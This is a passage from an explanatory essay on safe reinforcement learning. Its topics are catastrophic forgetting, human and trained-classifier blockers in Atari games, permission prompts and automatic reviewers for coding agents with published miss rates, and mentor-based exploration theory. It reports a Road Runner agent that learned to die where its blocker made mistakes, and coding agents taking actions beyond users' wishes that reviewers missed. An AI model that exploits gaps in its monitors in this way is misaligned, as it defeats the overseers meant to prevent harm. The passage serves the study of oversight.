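Removing random moves while training continued raised the rate from about one attempt in 83 episodes to one in 13, whereas it should have lowered the rate if chance were the main cause. Freezing the network lowered the rate with or without random moves, and a frozen agent without random moves made no attempts. The frozen network had therefore learned to avoid the danger, and only further training could make it forget this. The comparison without random moves is more convincing, because the fall from 0.012 to 0.003 attempts per episode with random moves is only about twice its standard error.

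Saunders and colleagues also watched the policy's probability of a catastrophic move during training. It kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

They do not explain why the rate rose when they removed randomness from the agent's choice of moves. One possibility is that occasional random attempts at the catastrophic move bring penalties that reinforce avoiding it. An agent that always takes its most probable move gets no penalty until the catastrophic move has become the most probable one.

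Freezing an agent's learning before deployment is a practical remedy if its designers check the version they freeze, but it is not an option for an agent that must keep adapting to its surroundings.

### Do larger networks forget less?

The networks in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and a larger one might retain both old and new lessons, but earlier evidence from Atari games is discouraging. Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, took agents whose scores had stopped rising and let a separate copy of the network continue from the point where each was stuck. The copy could learn the next part of the game without damaging what the original had learned about the first part. This raised the median score by 25%, whereas doubling the size of a single network and training it for twice as long raised it by 7.4%.

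Large pretrained models can forget much less. In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a robot-control model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) on one task after another. On one set of tasks, its success rate on earlier tasks fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average, although it never saw their data again. They trained it with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them. In this experiment, the model needed both its size and LoRA to retain earlier tasks this well. Without LoRA, the same model finished about 50 points below its starting success rate, and a policy with 12 million parameters finished about 54 points below its own, even with LoRA.

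*RL's Razor* (2025) examined supervised fine-tuning of language models, in which a model learns from fixed example answers. It reports that larger models started out more capable but still could not do well on a new task without losing substantial earlier ability.

Forgetting also occurs when the task never changes. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, trained language models with up to 8 billion parameters on a fixed set of problems. On mathematics, the largest model's final success rate on each problem was, on average, 17.5 percentage points below its best rate at any earlier checkpoint. The cause resembles the robot's cycle, because the model's current policy determines which answers it produces and so what it can learn from. When the model also trained on its own earlier successes, the gap shrank to 4.5 points.

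The robot tasks and the mathematics problems both tested whether a model could still do something it had practised. Remembering a danger that occurred only a few times is harder, because the model has far fewer examples to learn from and gets no new ones if it avoids the danger.

Some forgetting may even be useful. In *Forgetting is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) found forgetting in every deep-learning setting they tested, including a DQN on Cart-Pole. In several of these settings, a moderate amount of forgetting sped up learning. They also prove that a learner with exact Bayesian updates does not forget, but neural networks trained in the usual way approximate such updates at best.

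### What replay can preserve

In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) show how closely an agent's memory of a skill depends on the contents of its replay buffer. They trained three agents to park simulated cars in four ways, in turn, with 500,000 steps on each. Two of the agents, including one with a world model, lost the first skill soon after training on the second began. The third had a replay buffer of a million steps and kept the first skill until about step 1.25 million.

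At that point, half of the examples of the first skill had left the buffer. The skill began to fade even though the remaining examples still made up a quarter of the buffer. Falls would make up a far smaller share of the delivery robot's buffer from the start.

Nolle and colleagues also tried elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that were most important for earlier tasks. It reduced the average loss on earlier tasks only from about 0.90 to 0.76 on their scale. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares methods for reducing forgetting with algorithms designed to limit safety violations. The safety algorithms had lower safety costs than ordinary replay and weight consolidation, but forgot more. A version of weight consolidation that also took safety into account had the lowest safety cost, but reduced reward somewhat.

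Some recent safety methods again store dangerous experiences separately. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a network to predict whether the agent will stay safe over the next several steps, and keeps safe and unsafe examples in separate buffers. Violations become rare as the policy improves, and without a buffer for unsafe examples the predictor could forget how earlier failures happened. Lipton and colleagues introduced their danger buffer for the same reason. But both danger buffers start empty, so neither can prevent the first violation.

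## Blocking catastrophic actions before they happen

The robot is on square B again and proposes to move south, into the stairwell. This time a person controls the link between its program and its motors. The person cancels the move, keeps the robot where it is, and still sends the program a reward of −1,000,000. Nobody falls, but the table changes almost exactly as it would have after a real fall. With the numbers from the earlier example, the entry for south drops to 0.5 × (−1,000,000 + 0.9 × 4.5), or about −499,998, where a fall would have left −500,000. (The small difference arises because the episode continues from square B, where the best entry is 4.5.)

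Blocking makes the first try harmless, but the agent still has to propose the action before the penalty has any effect, so blocking does not contradict the argument about untried actions. The missing information comes from the blocker, the person or program that stops the action. In the example of the two buildings, a person can help only if they know more than the robot. Someone who has seen the floor plan can keep the door shut if it leads to the stairs and let the robot through if it leads to the lift.

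### A table of forbidden moves

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes an early version of this scheme. In its example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. It earns 1 point for reaching the goal, loses 200 for entering lava and gets nothing for any other square. When the agent tries to step into lava, the human blocks the move, reports that the agent is still on the same square, and sends a reward of −200 or lower. The agent gets no sign that anybody intervened. Because the human changes only what goes into and out of the agent, the scheme works with any learning algorithm.

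The system also stores each blocked move in a table and automatically blocks later attempts. Abel and colleagues suggest that the human can "retire" once the table holds every catastrophic action, which may require the agent to attempt each one once. If twenty moves lead into the stairwell, this takes twenty interventions instead of twenty falls. A person with a floor plan can check that the table is complete. Without a floor plan, a long period with no interventions might only mean that the robot has not yet tried the remaining moves.

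The human can block catastrophic actions without knowing the best route. Suppose the human estimates the value of each action to within β (beta) points, and blocks any action whose estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate in that state. This never blocks the best action, because its estimate is at most β too low and any other action's estimate is at most β too high. An action that passes can be at most 4β worse than the best one. So if the estimates are accurate to within 5 points, every permitted action is within 20 points of the best one, which rules out a 1,000-point fall.

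Abel and colleagues tested blocking in Catcher, a simplified version of Pong, where they counted it as a catastrophe if the paddle exceeded a speed limit. A short program did the blocking in place of a human. After 400,000 actions, an agent that received penalties without blocking performed nearly as well as the blocked agent, but its total return was about five times worse. This was an easy test for the blocker because a program can check a speed limit exactly.

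A table doesn't work when an environment has too many states to list. For such environments, Abel and colleagues proposed using a classifier instead, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort cases into "catastrophic" and "not catastrophic". Saunders and colleagues then built one.

### Training a classifier to take over

They used three Atari games and followed the same steps in each:

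1. A new agent started to play at reduced speed while a person watched every frame for about four and a half hours. When the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded every situation, the proposed action and whether the person blocked it.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a neural network to imitate the person's decisions.
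3. The network took over as blocker, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

The network scores each proposed action by how likely the person would be to block it, and the system blocks every action that scores above a threshold. A low threshold stops more catastrophes but also more harmless moves. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting with a threshold so low that the agent may be unable to learn the game, then raising it until the agent can learn.

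| Game | Catastrophe | What the trained blocker did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle gets close to the bottom of the screen | Moved the paddle up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | Made the same move without firing | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | Made the agent choose again | 0.0001 deaths per frame, compared with 0.005 without oversight |

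Agents without any oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In a baseline closer to ordinary practice, a person blocked the agents' catastrophic actions at first, but afterwards the agents only received penalties for them. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the best score any agent achieved, so an agent could never gain more from a catastrophe than it lost. The comparison in Space Invaders is weaker, because the learning algorithm cut every reward to +1 or −1. The baseline agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the games. In Pong, the learning-rate test showed that forgetting was the cause. Forgetting matters less when the blocker stays on permanently, because an agent that forgets only proposes catastrophic actions more often.

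Blocking did not seem to slow learning either. The blocked agents improved faster than the baseline agents and reached much higher scores.

The Pong blocker also worked on agents that were not used to train it. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other designs and learning algorithms, and by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing catastrophes.

### How the Road Runner agent found the blocker's mistakes

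In Road Runner, a coyote chases the player, who earns points by eating birdseed. Dying at the right moment on Level 1 sends the player back to repeat part of that level. An agent that has not mastered Level 2 can earn more points by repeating part of Level 1 than by advancing, so it learns to die deliberately.

The first blocker prevented the usual version of this trick, and deaths were rare early in training. But after 16 million frames, the death rate was almost as high as that of an agent with no oversight. The agent had learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. This position looked unlike the others, and the blocker presumably did not detect the danger.

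The agent tried many ways of dying at random. It received a penalty for deaths that the blocker caught and points for deaths that the blocker missed, so training made the missed kind more common without the agent needing to know that a blocker existed. An agent in this position learns to avoid whatever the blocker blocks, which is the same as avoiding catastrophes only if the blocker makes no mistakes. The blocker's accuracy on past data can overstate its reliability, because the agent's behaviour shifts towards the remaining errors.

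Saunders and colleagues then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker, found mistakes in the human labels, and spent 20 minutes correcting them. After retraining, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. This is 50 times lower than with no oversight, but it still amounts to about 100 deaths in a million frames.

### The cost of watching

The human must watch for long enough to collect a training set for the blocker. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time as

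C = t × ρ × N

- t is the average time a person needs to judge one observation, which was 0.8 seconds in Pong.
- ρ (rho) is the number of observations for each catastrophic attempt, which was 166.
- N is the number of catastrophic attempts that the blocker needs as examples, which was 120.

This gives 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about 16,000 seconds, which is a little over four hours. N was small (120) because the catastrophe was simple: the paddle moving too close to the bottom of the screen. ρ was small (166) because a new agent often enters the forbidden zone. After about 200,000 frames the Pong agent had learned to avoid the zone, and ρ rose to around 100,000. If the human had started with an agent that already avoided the zone this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 9.6 million seconds, which is about 110 days without a break, or more than 330 eight-hour shifts.

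So a blocker takes more effort to train when the agent is safer. The designers might still want one, since they cannot be certain the agent will stay cautious in a new setting.

Something similar happened in the Space Invaders experiment. The agent starts each game on the left, and after the human had blocked it from shooting the left-hand barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier. For many episodes it never went under the other two, so the human had no examples of the agent shooting them. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting those examples would take about 70 hours, so they started some episodes in the centre or on the right instead.

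They found no such easy solution for harder games. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player explores many rooms and can die by walking off ledges, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimate that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames.

One suggestion is to make the agent explore aggressively at the start, while the human is present, so that it attempts many catastrophic actions early. Another is to call the human only when the agent gets close to something dangerous or unfamiliar. However, the system that decides when to call would have to detect every new kind of catastrophe itself.

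### What a human cannot block

A human takes at least a tenth of a second to judge an observation, while a walking robot may adjust its balance hundreds of times per second. Saunders and colleagues could slow their games down, but a designer can't do the same to a robot that is falling. Even when a designer can slow the task, as with many computer tasks, the agent may then get too little experience to learn from.

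Catastrophes that become unavoidable well before they happen are also difficult to block. Once the heavily loaded robot is too close to the stairs to brake, blocking its next move does not help. Abel and colleagues raise the same problem for a fast car. In the Atari experiments, a last-moment move could prevent every catastrophe, so the overseer needed no skill at the games. The good results in Pong and Space Invaders are therefore weak evidence about dangers that only an expert would see coming.

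Finally, the overseer has to recognise the danger, which is obvious on a Pong screen but much less so in a line of code. A classifier trained on the overseer's decisions will also learn the overseer's mistakes.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

Coding agents are language-model systems that edit files and run commands on a user's computer. A wrong command can delete a database or expose a password, so many of these agents pause to ask the user's permission. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode that pauses before most actions that change files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. The user acts like the human overseer in the Atari experiments, but the main purpose is to prevent harm, not to train the agent.

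Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approve 93% of the commands Claude Code asks to run, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. Most of these commands are probably harmless, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, which suggests that they examine some requests more carefully than others.

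To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did not run anything dangerous. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects and had less to lose than a real developer, so they may have been less careful than usual. They also knew that somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful.

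Developers' own accounts support this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Knowing about the risks did not seem to help. Of the respondents who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. This gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

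Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time and clicked through familiar prompts. The study suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. This seems sensible, since a reversible error needs much less scrutiny than a permanent one.

Inattention has contributed to real accidents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without a prompt. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not what it would do to the files.

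The labour formula helps explain this. When ρ is high, the overseer spends almost all the time approving harmless actions. Saunders and colleagues counted the hours this would take and assumed that the person would stay alert throughout. The testers' results suggest that attention also declines, so the overseer may become worse at blocking catastrophic actions as the agent improves.

### Classifiers in place of users

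Developers have responded by handing approval to a second model, much as the trained blocker took over from the human in Pong. In Claude Code this is called auto mode, and new terminal sessions now start in it. Some low-risk actions, such as reading files or editing files inside the project, skip the check. For the rest, a quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first flags. On its own, the first stage would block 8.5% of ordinary actions and miss 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the second stage cuts false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%, the same trade-off as with the blocker's threshold in the Atari games.

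OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area that limits the damage its actions can do. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that reviews Codex's requests to act outside the sandbox. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside OpenAI, 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

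The two companies have published these error rates:

| Agent | Test | Type of error | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's wishes | Missed | 17% |
| Claude Code | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 5.7% |
| Claude Code | 10,000 ordinary actions by employees | False alarm | 0.4% |
| Claude Code | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed | 11% |
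| Codex | Synthetic actions that went too far | Missed | 9.7% |
| Codex | Synthetic attacks through instructions hidden in content | Missed | 0.7% |
| Codex | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Refused, mostly false alarms | 0.9% |

The two products were tested differently, so these rates can't be used to rank them. The 17% figure is the only miss rate based on real incidents, but it comes from just 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic explains that the set is small because someone has to capture and label each dangerous action from a real session. Trębacz and colleagues used synthetic cases because OpenAI's internal traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Both companies have faced the problem seen with the careful Pong agent, which rarely produced the examples its blocker needed.

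In the tester study, the classifier stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The humans caught six that it allowed, so using both would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of the flagged sessions in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

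These blockers are clearly better than an inattentive user, but they fall far short of the "never once" standard. If a blocker misses 10% of dangerous actions and its errors are independent, an agent that attempts ten of them will get at least one through about 65% of the time. This is one reason to stop an agent after repeated refusals, as both systems do. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating automatic review as a guarantee of security. Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, which only helps if they review more carefully than the testers did.

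### When the blocker lacks the information

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates when the danger depends on something the automatic checker doesn't know. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, gave routine maintenance tasks to Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files without mentioning that some belonged to a colleague. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond what the user was entitled to change, and blocked 10% to 37% of the permitted ones.

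Of the 143 actions that should have been blocked, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. A careful human with the same information might have approved many of them too. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request and resubmitted the same actions, miss rates fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms fell to 2–3%. Using a stronger model as the checker did not reliably help.

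They then gave the agents the rules from the start and reran all 128 maintenance tasks on each product. None of the agents proposed an action that broke the rules, so the blockers had nothing to block. When the designer or user can state a rule in advance, giving it to the agent takes less work and is safer than waiting for a violation to block.

The blocker may also be unable to predict what a command will do. The same instruction to clear out temporary files can be harmless in one project and delete the source code in another, because its effect depends on a script stored in the project. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that first runs the command in an isolated copy of the workspace. A model then reads a short report of the effects and decides whether to keep the result or restore the earlier state. Of 682 tasks with a hidden danger, 6.7%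 ended in harm with this system, compared with at least 14.8% with each of six existing systems.

They also built 102 pairs of tasks that differed only in the code inside a tool, which was destructive in one task and harmless in the other. Adding the report of effects cut the rate at which their model blocked the harmless versions from 61.8% to 1.0%, and harm in the destructive versions fell from 17.6% to 7.8%. Without the report, the model had been guessing, so making it stricter would only have blocked more of the harmless versions along with more of the destructive ones.

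This method works only if the system can undo the action. The system can restore a deleted file from the saved copy, but it cannot recall a message that has already reached another computer, so Wu, Chen and their colleagues disconnect the test area from the network.

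## Asking a mentor before acting in unfamiliar situations

A blocker has to check every action an agent proposes, and most of those actions are harmless. The agent can instead ask for help itself. For example, when a delivery robot reaches a door it has never opened, it stops and asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. No one has to watch its ordinary moves. But the robot must recognise that the door is unfamiliar, because no one is there to stop it if it fails to ask.

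A blocker has to recognise a dangerous action when an agent proposes it, whereas a mentor only has to act safely. Cohen and colleagues prefer blocking wherever a person can recognise the risks, because it interferes least with the agent. In complex environments, though, they expect some dangerous sequences of actions to be so complicated that a person would miss the danger if an agent proposed them, but would also never carry them out.

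Asking for help also depends on the agent's cooperation. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut accepts that an agent with the wrong goals might hide its uncertainty. He proposes training agents to ask for help, not relying on their requests to catch agents that are already misbehaving.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues set out a mathematical model of this arrangement in 2024. The agent meets T situations in turn. In each one it either chooses an action or asks the mentor, who shows it which action to take. Every action has a payoff μ (mu) between 0 and 1, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened before. The agent tries to maximize the product

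μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

which is its probability of getting through all T steps without a catastrophe.

Most learning theory adds payoffs instead of multiplying them, so an agent's average payoff can be high even when disaster is likely. If the payoff at each step is the probability of surviving that step, an agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step has only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps (0.999^1000). To have a 99% chance, it needs a payoff of about 0.99999 at every step.

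Lowering the average risk over time isn't enough either. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 steps, and each mistake has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The average risk is only 0.05% per step, but the agent has a 0.6% chance of surviving. Over 100 times as many steps, with only 10 times as many mistakes, the average risk falls to 0.005% per step, but survival becomes practically impossible.

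Plaut and colleagues therefore look at the total gap between the mentor's probability of survival and the agent's, which they call regret. They require regret to approach zero as the length of the run, T, grows. Some risk remains throughout any run, but the designer sets the agent's caution according to the run's planned length, so that the total risk is smaller for longer runs. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help to approach zero as T grows.

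The agent never observes its payoffs. A robot that crosses a wet floor safely does not find out whether its chance of slipping was one in ten or one in a million. The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, so it does not need a penalty or a violation to learn.

### Why occasional questions can fail

Their first theorem shows that, in general, if the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1. In the worst case, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor could avoid one with certainty.

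The proof uses a simple world, which I have filled in with numbers. Each situation is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. The agent has two actions, and in each section a coin flip has settled which one is perfectly safe and which is slightly risky. Its risk is zero at the edges of a section and rises to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, so it averages 1 in 40,000.

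The agent takes a million steps and asks 1,000 questions. An answer in one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has no information about at least 9,000 sections. It can only guess there, and it is wrong about half the time. It makes about 450,000 mistakes, which leave it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of surviving.

The number of sections must be greater than the number of questions, or the agent could ask about every section. It must also be smaller than the number of steps, because with too many sections each mistake is too mild to matter much. If there were a million sections here, an agent that guessed wrong every time would still have at least a 61% chance of surviving. If the agent's rate of asking approaches zero, a suitable number of sections always exists.

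### Two assumptions that make it possible

The positive theorem rules out worlds of this kind. Its first assumption, local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

If L is 0.01 and the agent borrows advice from a situation 0.1 units away, it adds at most 0.001 to its risk.

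The distance doesn't have to be physical, so two neighbouring squares can count as far apart if one is beside a wall and the other beside the stairwell. Plaut and colleagues' 2025 paper gives a medical example. If the risk of cancer jumped once a spot on an X-ray exceeded 3 mm, a good measure would treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different. The agent doesn't need to know L, but it does need reliable distances. Much of the difficulty is therefore in choosing the distance measure, since somebody has to make sure that dangerous differences count as large ones.

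Local generalisation is not enough by itself. The world with 10,000 sections satisfies it, yet the agent would still have to learn 10,000 unrelated facts. The second assumption is therefore that the mentor's policy belongs to a known set of policies simple enough to learn from examples. Suppose the mentor always slows down within d metres of the stairs, and the robot knows everything about this rule except d. Each answer narrows the possible range for d, and soon few situations fall inside it.

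An adversary could still keep choosing distances inside the remaining range. Plaut and colleagues address this with either of two assumptions. The first is that the set of policies has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, and the situations are not too concentrated in one place. The second is that the set has a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure, which limits how many mistakes a learner needs to make even if an adversary picks the situations.

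Their algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weight when the policy disagrees with one of the mentor's answers.
2. At each step it picks a candidate at random, favouring those with high weights, and looks at the action that candidate proposes.
3. It finds the most similar stored situation in which the mentor took that same action. If even this one is too far away, the agent asks for help.
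4. It also asks at random from time to time, which keeps the weights improving.

The weights make mistakes rare, and the distance check limits the risk from each one. For example, 1,000 mistakes that each carry a one-in-a-million risk add at most 0.1 percentage points to the total risk. Plaut and colleagues prove that, up to constant factors, the regret shrinks at least as fast as T^(−1/(2n+1)) × log T, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation.

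Each ingredient is necessary in some form:

- Without local generalisation, any departure from the mentor's action could be fatal. The agent would have to copy the mentor without a single error, and Plaut and colleagues show that this is impossible in general even when the policy is learnable.
- Without a learnable policy, the agent can face the world with 10,000 sections.
- Without a mentor, it is back in the example of the two buildings.
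- With an unsafe mentor, the theorem still holds but is worth little, because it only promises that the agent will be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no safe mentor exists, it may be better not to build the application.

### When a mistake changes everything that follows

In the 2024 model, the agent's only goal is to avoid catastrophe, and the agent and mentor are compared on the same sequence of situations. But a delivery robot also has to deliver parcels, and each move determines where it will be next. The 2025 paper extends the result to environments with irreversible changes, an unlimited number of states and no resets, where the agent starts with no experience.

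Regret here is the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's when they start from the same place and run separately. If the mentor takes the lift and the robot falls down the stairs, the robot's regret includes the reward from every delivery it misses from then on. Cohen and colleagues' weaker standard does not count those losses.

Plaut and colleagues prove that both the regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than the number of steps T, roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). The average regret per step and the rate of asking therefore both approach zero as T grows.

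The algorithm is the same as before. Once the agent leaves the mentor's path, it might lose all its remaining reward, which is at most T points if each step earns at most 1. If the total chance of leaving the path is 1%, the expected loss is at most about 1% of T. This is why the first model had to make the total risk small, since a small average risk per step would still allow the agent to lose almost everything.

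The extension keeps the earlier assumptions and adds some. Borrowed advice must lead to nearly the same next states as the right advice would, and the agent must see the full state of its environment. It must also measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has such a detector and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

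The number of questions is a further obstacle. By the proven bound, halving the rate at which the agent asks takes about 16 times as many steps if situations have one dimension, and about four million times as many if they have ten. One suggested remedy is to give the agent a set of recorded examples at the start, which could reduce the number of questions considerably.

### Bayesian agents and traps

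Another line of work replaces distances with a Bayesian agent's beliefs about which world it is in.

An earlier result by Cohen and colleagues shows that an agent that explores enough to become optimal in every possible world normally ends up destroying or incapacitating itself. Suppose the agent has opened a door fifty times and decides never to open it again. In some possible world, identical so far, opening it a fifty-first time brings maximum reward forever. The agent cannot rule this out, so to guarantee that it does well in every world it must try again, and the same reasoning applies to the fifty-second attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives k attempts with probability 0.99^k, which approaches zero as k grows. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He sensibly never tested it, but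 that meant giving up any guarantee of finding the best policy.

An agent called Mentee leaves exploration to a mentor instead of exploring on its own. It is more likely to ask the mentor to act when it expects to learn more from watching. It has only a finite amount to learn, so its rate of asking approaches zero, and in the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor. But when Mentee acts alone, it simply maximizes expected reward, so a mistaken belief can still lead it into a trap.

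Cohen and Hutter address that weakness with the pessimistic agent described earlier, which plans for the worst of its plausible world models. At a setting of 95%, the plausible models are the most probable ones, added until their combined probability reaches 95%. The agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random from its beliefs and uses them to calculate how well the mentor would do. It asks the mentor to act if that result beats its own worst-case plan by more than a random margin, or if its own plan might earn nothing.

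The proof that a sufficiently pessimistic agent avoids unprecedented events turns the two-worlds argument into a safeguard. For any event that has never happened, such as a fall down the stairs, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event first occurs, then predicts zero reward from that point on. Experience without a fall can't provide evidence against this model, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always takes it into account and either chooses a different action or asks the mentor. The designer doesn't need to define the event or anticipate it.

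The required pessimism can be extreme. If β is the share of belief that the agent covers and w is the probability it gave the rival world at the start, the chance that the agent ever causes the event for the first time is at most

(1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million and the designer wants this chance to be at most 1%, β must be at least 99.999999%.

The agent can still outperform its mentor. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 0.5. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more often, since neither choice is new. Plaut and colleagues' agent never observes rewards and learns only to copy, so it has no comparable way to outperform its mentor.

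| | Agent that uses distances (2025) | Pessimistic agent (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs at the start | A learnable set of policies and perfect distances | Beliefs that include the real world and the mentor's real policy |
| What it must observe | The full state | Possibly only part of the state, but also its rewards |
| Computing power | Very large | Unlimited, except with very simple models |
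| Comparison with the mentor | Includes all losses since the start | Starts from the agent's current position |
| Number of questions | Has a proven limit for any length of run | Rate approaches zero, but possibly very late |

The pessimistic agent needs no measure of similarity, so its guarantee is more general, but I think the first approach is closer to something an engineer could build. Imperfect detectors of unfamiliar situations already exist, while nobody can list every possible world and calculate with all of them.

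### Experiments with asking for help

Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version of Mentee on a ten-by-ten grid. Each square had a 20% chance of containing a trap that, once entered, deducted 30 points on every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher on average than both its mentor and three agents that explored on their own until they fell into traps. It asked the mentor on about 6.7% of steps. This is encouraging, but the agent knew in advance what kinds of square the grid could contain, so the test provides little evidence about unforeseen dangers.

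*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes a harder test in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. The agent was trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained with coins in varied places, served as the mentor.

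In the first version, the agent could ask for help when it was unsure which action to take. Help improved the results, but the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and rarely when the coin came into view. If the misplaced object had been a stairwell, the agent would have asked too late. An agent that asked equally often but at random moments did significantly better. Using a dedicated anomaly detector to decide when to ask worked only as well as asking at random.

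To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the agent should ask. The program given the game's image asked on 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and on none without it. The other was given only the agent's internal representation of the game, and asked more often when the coin was absent (13.4%) than when it was present (6.1%). This suggests the agent never learned to represent the coin, presumably because it could always succeed in training by running to the wall. A detector that relies on an agent's internal representation will miss any danger the agent has not learned to represent.

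Czempin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2026 with a mentor who took over for the rest of the level. According to Plaut, the sophisticated detectors again did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods asked with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer an agent wandered, the more likely the mentor was to have taken over. Plaut points out that this works only because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

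When no mentor is available, an agent can decline to act, as in the model of Liaw and Plaut. Plaut describes a 2025 test of this idea by Bonagiri and colleagues, who gave 12 language models 144 tasks involving software tools. They told the models to quit whenever they could not rule out negative consequences. Another language model scored the results from 0 to 3. Compared with the standard instructions, safety rose by 0.40 points on average and helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The experiment did not test a general reminder to be careful for comparison, so the option of quitting may not account for all of the improvement.

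## Predicting a catastrophe with a learned world model

Suppose the robot on square B has never fallen and has nobody to ask, but has a world model. Before it moves, it uses the model to predict where a step south would lead. The model predicts that the robot would land at the bottom of the stairs, which the designer's rule scores at −1,000,000. The robot puts this number into the usual formula, and the entry for south drops from 0 to −500,000, as it would after a real fall. This is the main exception to the argument that a penalty has no effect until an agent incurs it, because the robot has only predicted the fall.

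The exception requires two separate abilities. The agent must predict what its action will lead to, and it must recognise that result as catastrophic. The robot can fail at either one:

- It may have the right rule for scoring falls but a model that predicts ordinary floor south of B. The predicted reward is then 0, and so is the entry for south.
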